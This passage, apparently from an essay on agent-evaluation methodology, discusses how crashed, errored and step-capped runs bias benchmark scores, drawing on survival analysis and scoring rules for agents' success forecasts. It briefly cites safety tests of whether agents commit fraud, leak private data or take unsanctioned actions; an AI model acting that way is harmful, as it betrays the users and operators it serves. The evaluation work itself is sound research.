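Tripling the allowance removed nearly two thirds of the crashes without clearly raising the score. Most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Leaving the crashes out of the score under the strictest setting would therefore have overstated the model's accuracy there.

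Beyond three times the specified resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4, so at least half of the gain came from runs that hadn't crashed. The extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impractical, such as relying on large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and matched.

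Even random failures can bias a score. If each call to a model has a 0.1% chance of ending the run, 98% of runs with 20 calls survive, but only 74% of runs with 300 calls do. Suppose that half the tasks take 20 calls and have an 80% success rate, while the other half take 300 calls and have a 30% success rate. The true overall success rate is 55%, but the rate among surviving runs is about 58.5%, because more of the long runs are missing. Rerunning the lost runs restores the balance between tasks, but it may still favor quick attempts at each task, since those are more likely to survive.

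*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of when models take unsanctioned actions, checked for this kind of bias. About 6% of its runs failed. More than 95% of the recorded errors came from external infrastructure, such as a failure to fetch an access key, and they occurred in bursts during which every new run failed. Most failures therefore probably happened before the model had written anything, so they are unlikely to have depended on its behavior.

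Buchanan and colleagues removed a much larger share of Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs from their analysis, roughly 27%. These included runs with provider interruptions, login errors, sandbox crashes and setup timeouts. The filter is based on the type of error, which doesn't always indicate the cause. It would probably drop a run in which the agent crashed its own sandbox by using too much memory, but keep one that timed out because the provider was slow. The 27% is also a single total, so it doesn't show whether some agents lost many more runs than others.

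*From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tests agents that look up information and then act on it, reports such losses as coverage, the number of scored runs divided by the number planned. In its additional experiments, coverage was 2,062 of 2,073 runs, or 99.5%. One of its analyses counts every unscored run as unsuccessful, which avoids dropping difficult runs but also counts infrastructure failures against the agent.

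*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) keeps every error in the denominator, including failed installations. Five Terminal-Bench tasks ended in a test timeout at every reasoning setting of its agent. These timeouts lower the score by the same amount at each setting, so they don't affect comparisons between settings.

### How Inspect records errors

Inspect scores a run that hits a limit, but by default it doesn't score one that ends in an error, and the first error stops the whole evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* describes settings that instead let an evaluator tolerate a certain number or share of errors, retry the affected runs, or score whatever the agent had done before the error.

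These choices can change the accuracy figure. In UK AISI's example of four runs, Inspect leaves out the run with the scoring error, and the accuracy is 1/2. If the error had happened while the agent was working, and the evaluator had scored the agent's partial work as incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3.

Retries can also introduce bias. If a bug in the agent appears only on certain tasks, the agent gets more attempts at those tasks than at others. The UK AI Security Institute recommends checking afterward whether the results of retried runs differed significantly from those of other runs.

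By default, Inspect doesn't treat a refusal that the provider flags as an error, so it scores what the agent produced. One setting turns these refusals into errors, which normally removes them from the score. Two evaluators could therefore run the same model on the same tasks, with one counting its refusals and the other leaving them out.

Repeated runs can hide an exclusion. If an agent attempts a task twice and the grader marks one attempt correct but can't score the other, Inspect's default average for the task is 1. UK AISI notes that the summary then lists one scored task and no unscored ones. The unscored attempt appears only in the records of the individual runs.

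## Treating a capped run's outcome as unknown

An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent would eventually complete a task can keep a capped run in the analysis and treat its outcome as unknown. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) does this when scoring agents' running estimates of their own success. The paper borrows this approach, called censoring, from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens.

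### Censoring

Suppose doctors follow cancer patients for five years to see when the disease returns. If a patient's cancer hasn't returned when the study ends, the doctors don't know whether it will return later, so the patient's outcome is censored. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, a medical statistics paper, calls this "administrative censoring" when the follow-up period ends before the event. The doctors should use the fact that the patient went five years without a relapse, rather than record the patient as cured or drop them from the study.

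According to the tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I*, the standard methods work only if censoring carries no information about what happens next. A patient who leaves the study must be as likely to relapse later as one who stays. This assumption fails if patients leave because they are getting worse.

A fixed iteration cap resembles the end of a medical study, but it gives every run the same limit. Patients often join a study at different times, so doctors follow some for longer and can see what happens in later years. If every run is capped at 45 steps, there is no data on later steps.

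*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis to agents. The event is the agent's first "claim", which ends the run. An agent that hasn't made a claim by step 20 is censored at that step. One result is the average number of steps before a claim, counting only the first 20. This average requires no guess about later steps, but it measures when agents stop, not whether they succeed.

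### Scoring an agent's forecasts

Raghu and colleagues study agents that state, at every step, the probability that they will eventually complete the task. An operator could use these forecasts to decide when a person should take over. For a forecast F, the main score is

log F if the run succeeds, and log(1 − F) if it fails.

Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. An agent gets the best average score by reporting its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, while a forecast of 50% scores −0.69 and one of 90% scores −0.76. The score for a whole run is a weighted average over its steps, usually with more weight on early steps.

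A capped run has no observed outcome to put into this formula. Raghu and colleagues therefore introduce q, the probability that the stopped run would have succeeded if it had continued. Each forecast in a capped run then scores

q × log F + (1 − q) × log(1 − F).

They prove that, with the correct q, reporting the true probability is still the best strategy at every step before the stop.

However, q is usually unknown. For such cases, Raghu and colleagues offer a simple score that sets q to zero, which leaves log(1 − F), the same score as for a failed run. This corresponds to counting a capped run as incorrect when computing accuracy.

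The next table shows the effect on a single forecast if the stopped run really had a 24% chance of success.

| Forecast of success | Score with q = 0 | Score with q = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −1.11 |
| 24% | −0.27 | −0.55 |
| 40% | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −2.30 | −1.78 |

The accurate forecast of 24% scores best when q is correct, but if q is set to zero, the agent would score better by forecasting 1%. The simple score rates forecasts below 50% too favorably and those above 50% too unfavorably.

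### Which stops qualify

The method depends on two assumptions:

- For a given task, the stopping rule is independent of when the outcome would have been settled.
- Once the evaluator knows everything that happened before the stop, the stop itself adds no information about whether the run would have succeeded.

A step budget that the evaluator fixes in advance most clearly meets both assumptions. A monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail violates the first. WorldBench's loop detector, which ends a run after five identical actions, probably violates it too.

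Raghu and colleagues also exclude parser failures, in which the harness can't read the agent's output. The agent causes these itself, and an agent that writes malformed commands is probably more likely to fail the task. A random provider outage seems to meet both assumptions, but rerunning the task is simpler.

An agent that knows its budget is a harder case, because it may wait until its last action to answer, as many did in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. The cap then affects when the agent answers, so continuing a stopped run doesn't show what the agent would have done with a larger budget from the start. Raghu and colleagues didn't mention a step budget in the prompts they used.

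The experiments tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on four benchmarks, including StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that require searching, Tau2-Bench, which simulates customer service, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Each benchmark had a fixed budget based on its difficulty.

| Benchmark | Step budget | Runs | Finished | Hit the budget | Parser failures | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
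| HotpotQA | 7 | 2,000 | 1,529 | 458 (22.9%) | 13 | 0 |
| StrategyQA | 16 | 2,290 | 2,229 | 59 (2.6%) | 2 | 0 |
| Tau2-Bench | 50 | 278 | 201 | 1 (0.4%) | 0 | 76 |
| WebShop | 30 | 500 | 163 | 145 (29.0%) | 192 | 0 |

The 76 other endings on Tau2-Bench were mostly tool errors, which the researchers also excluded.

### WebShop: a better score from assumed failures

On WebShop, the researchers set aside the 192 parser failures, which left 308 runs, 145 (47%) of them censored. They based the forecasts on the agent's stated confidence, which they recalibrated to match success rates because models tend to state very high confidence.

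Including the capped runs raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657, an improvement of 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188). This happened because the simple score counted all 145 capped runs as failures and the forecasts were low, at 38% on average, not because the agent did better.

The published scores imply that about 118 of the 163 finished runs succeeded, or 72%. If capped runs count as failures, the rate is 118/308, or 38%, which matches the average forecast, so the recalibration seems to have already counted them as failures. Forecasts of about 38% score badly on runs that succeed 72% of the time, and they score better when 145 assumed failures are added to the sample. Much of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that q is zero and is not evidence about the capped runs.

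The capped runs were three times as long as the finished ones (30 steps against 9.9), but this is weak evidence that their tasks were harder, because a run that hits a 30-step budget always has 30 steps. Raghu and colleagues take the difference as a sign of harder tasks, which is plausible. The agent's average forecast is more informative. It differed by only 0.007 between the two groups, so the agent's confidence barely predicted whether a run would hit the cap.

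Including the capped runs can also change which forecasts look best. The researchers compared the agent's recalibrated confidence with a baseline that gives every run the same forecast. Under a weighting that strongly favors early steps, the agent's confidence beat the baseline by 0.0079 on finished runs but lost by 0.0025 once they added the capped runs. It stayed ahead under the other three weightings, by a smaller margin. These gaps are tiny. Forecasts based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words averaged 70%, and their score fell much more, from −2.53 to −4.59.

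### Estimating q by continuing the runs

The most direct way to estimate q is to resume a stopped run several times and count the successes. Raghu and colleagues did this with a sample of 100 HotpotQA runs that had hit the seven-step budget, continuing each one up to ten times with the same model and harness. They kept the 87 runs that had at least five continuations with usable results.

The average q was 0.24, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.33, but few runs were near the average. No continuation succeeded in 59 of the 87 runs, while more than half succeeded in another 20. The cap therefore stopped a large group of runs that were probably stuck and a smaller group that would probably have succeeded.

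Setting q to zero made the recalibrated forecasts look better than they were, with a score of −0.469 instead of −0.574. It made the agent's raw confidence, which was usually too high, look worse, with a score of −1.925 instead of −1.287.

The same estimate can be applied to accuracy. About 891 of the 2,000 HotpotQA runs (44.6%) were correct. If 24% of the 458 capped runs would have succeeded, eventual accuracy would be about 50%. The interval for q gives a range of 48% to 52%, assuming the 87 runs are typical of the rest.

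The value of q depends on the cap. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks involving text and images, compares caps of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Raising the cap from 5 to 10 increased success rates and sharply reduced the share of runs that failed at the cap, but raising it from 10 to 15 changed little. An estimate of q made at a tight cap would therefore be too high for a loose one.

### Bounds on eventual accuracy

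Without continuations, an evaluator can still work out the possible range. Let q̄ be the average q of the out-of-function runs. Then

eventual accuracy = accuracy + OOF rate × q̄.

Since q̄ is between 0 and 1, eventual accuracy is at least the published accuracy and at most that accuracy plus the OOF rate. *Survival Analysis Part IV* describes a similar check in medical research, a "best case – worst case" analysis for patients who may have left a study because they were ill.

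The next table applies the formula to Jeon and colleagues' HotpotQA results for Ministral. The middle column uses the 24% from the other HotpotQA experiment only as an illustration.

| Method | No capped run succeeds | 24% succeed | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Shared | 35.93% | 37.12% | 40.88% |
| FullShared | 32.78% | 34.84% | 41.36% |
| DroidSpeak | 34.48% | 36.46% | 42.73% |
| BaseShared | 35.85% | 37.63% | 43.28% |
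| BaseLRShared | 35.32% | 36.81% | 41.52% |

Non-Shared's range is 35.93% to 40.88%, and FullShared's is 32.78% to 41.36%. The ranges overlap, so these figures alone don't prove that Non-Shared would eventually be more accurate, but FullShared would be unlikely to overtake it. If the same fraction q̄ of capped runs would have succeeded under both methods, q̄ would have to be above 3.15/3.63, or 87%, for FullShared to overtake Non-Shared. Even if none of Non-Shared's capped runs would have succeeded, 37% of FullShared's would have to.

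The comparison between Non-Shared and BaseShared is much more sensitive to q̄. If both have the same q̄, BaseShared leads once q̄ exceeds about 3%. The threshold is the same for v, the value of a missing answer in the weighted score, because a run with a 3% chance of becoming correct is worth 3% of a correct run.

The real q̄ for Ministral may well be below 24%, because the 45-step cap probably gave the agents more room to finish than Gemma had with seven steps. The differences in model and harness could also raise or lower the figure.

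For LLaMA, the ranges for Non-Shared and FullShared don't overlap. Even if all of FullShared's capped runs had succeeded, it would have had 2,331 correct runs, two fewer than Non-Shared already had. Non-Shared therefore ranks higher on these 6,000 runs per method, whatever would have happened after the cap. But the ranges don't include the uncertainty from testing only 300 questions, and a two-run gap is far too small to show that Non-Shared would also rank higher on other questions.

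### Success within the budget and eventual success

There is a strong objection to treating a capped run's outcome as unknown. If a benchmark tests whether an agent can complete a task within 45 steps, a run that reaches step 45 without an answer has failed, and the evaluator has observed that failure.

In some benchmarks, the task is meaningful only because of the budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto et al., 2026) tests whether agents can label millions of items cheaply, for example by training a small model or writing a program. The agent has ten hours and five million tokens, which isn't enough to have a large model read every item. When the task was to judge how well products match shoppers' searches, having Claude Opus 5 label each item separately would have cost an estimated $17,273, with a quality score of 0.609. Within the budget, the model scored 0.499 for $26. With unlimited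 tokens, an agent could label the items one by one, and the benchmark would no longer measure the skill it was designed to test. So it is right that the harness stops the run when the budget runs out and replaces any missing labels with uninformative ones.

A similar choice arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses tasks with no natural time limit, where developers interrupt training just so they can restart the environment and give the program more varied experience. The paper calls it a common mistake to treat such an interruption as a real ending, because the program then learns as if no further reward had been available. It proposes adding an estimate of the future reward from the last state, which plays much the same role as q. If the time limit were part of the task, there would be no future reward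 to add.

A run's chance of eventual success can differ from its chance of success within the budget. Suppose that, from a certain point in a run, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing correctly within the budget, a 20% chance of finishing with a wrong answer and a 30% chance of hitting the cap. If a third of the capped runs would succeed if they continued, the agent's chance of eventual success is 60%, compared with 50% within the budget.

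Raghu and colleagues prove that an agent does best under their simple score by reporting the probability of success within the budget. They treat this as a flaw because they want to measure forecasts of eventual success, but setting q to zero is exactly right for an evaluator who wants forecasts of success within the budget. Their prompts asked for the probability that the task "will eventually be solved correctly", so an agent that answered accurately would lose points under the simple score.

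A change to an agent can even improve one kind of success and reduce the other. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) tests agents that look up information in a memory store. The evaluators set a budget of two lookups but applied it only after the runs had ended. Qwen3-8B originally had a low step limit. The evaluators then repeated every run that had exactly two lookups, this time with a limit of six steps. The first row of the next table is calculated on the assumption that every run within the budget was either correct or wrong.

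| Qwen3-8B, 10,000 runs | Original step limit | With the six-step reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct within two lookups | 61.5% | 52.8% |
| Wrong within two lookups | 38.5% | 9.6% |
| More than two lookups | 0% | 37.7% |
| Correct in the end | 61.5% | 63.2% |

Eventual success rose by 1.7 points, while success within two lookups fell by almost 9 points. A user who pays for each lookup would prefer the original setting, though the new one would be slightly better for someone who only cares about the final answer. About 28% of the runs that used more than two lookups ended with a correct answer.

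These reruns also show a limit of the bounds, which describe what would happen if stopped runs continued and everything else stayed the same. The higher step limit also changed runs that had previously finished within the budget, and some answers that had been correct after two lookups took longer or became wrong. Score changes under Terminal-Bench 2.1's extended time limits are ambiguous for the same reason if the agents know how much time they have.

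The cautious way to score an unknown outcome depends on what the test counts as success. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an international exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. A run is labelled "NA" if, for example, a technical failure makes it impossible to tell whether the agent would have acted safely. The pass rate is the number of safe runs divided by the total number of tasks, so an NA run lowers it as much as an unsafe run does, which is the cautious choice for a safety test.

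In a test of whether an agent can break into a computer network, success is the dangerous outcome, so counting capped runs as failures gives the lowest possible estimate of the danger. An attacker may be able to run the agent for more steps than the evaluator did. Until someone has continued the stopped runs, it is safer to plan for the upper bound, which is accuracy plus the OOF rate.
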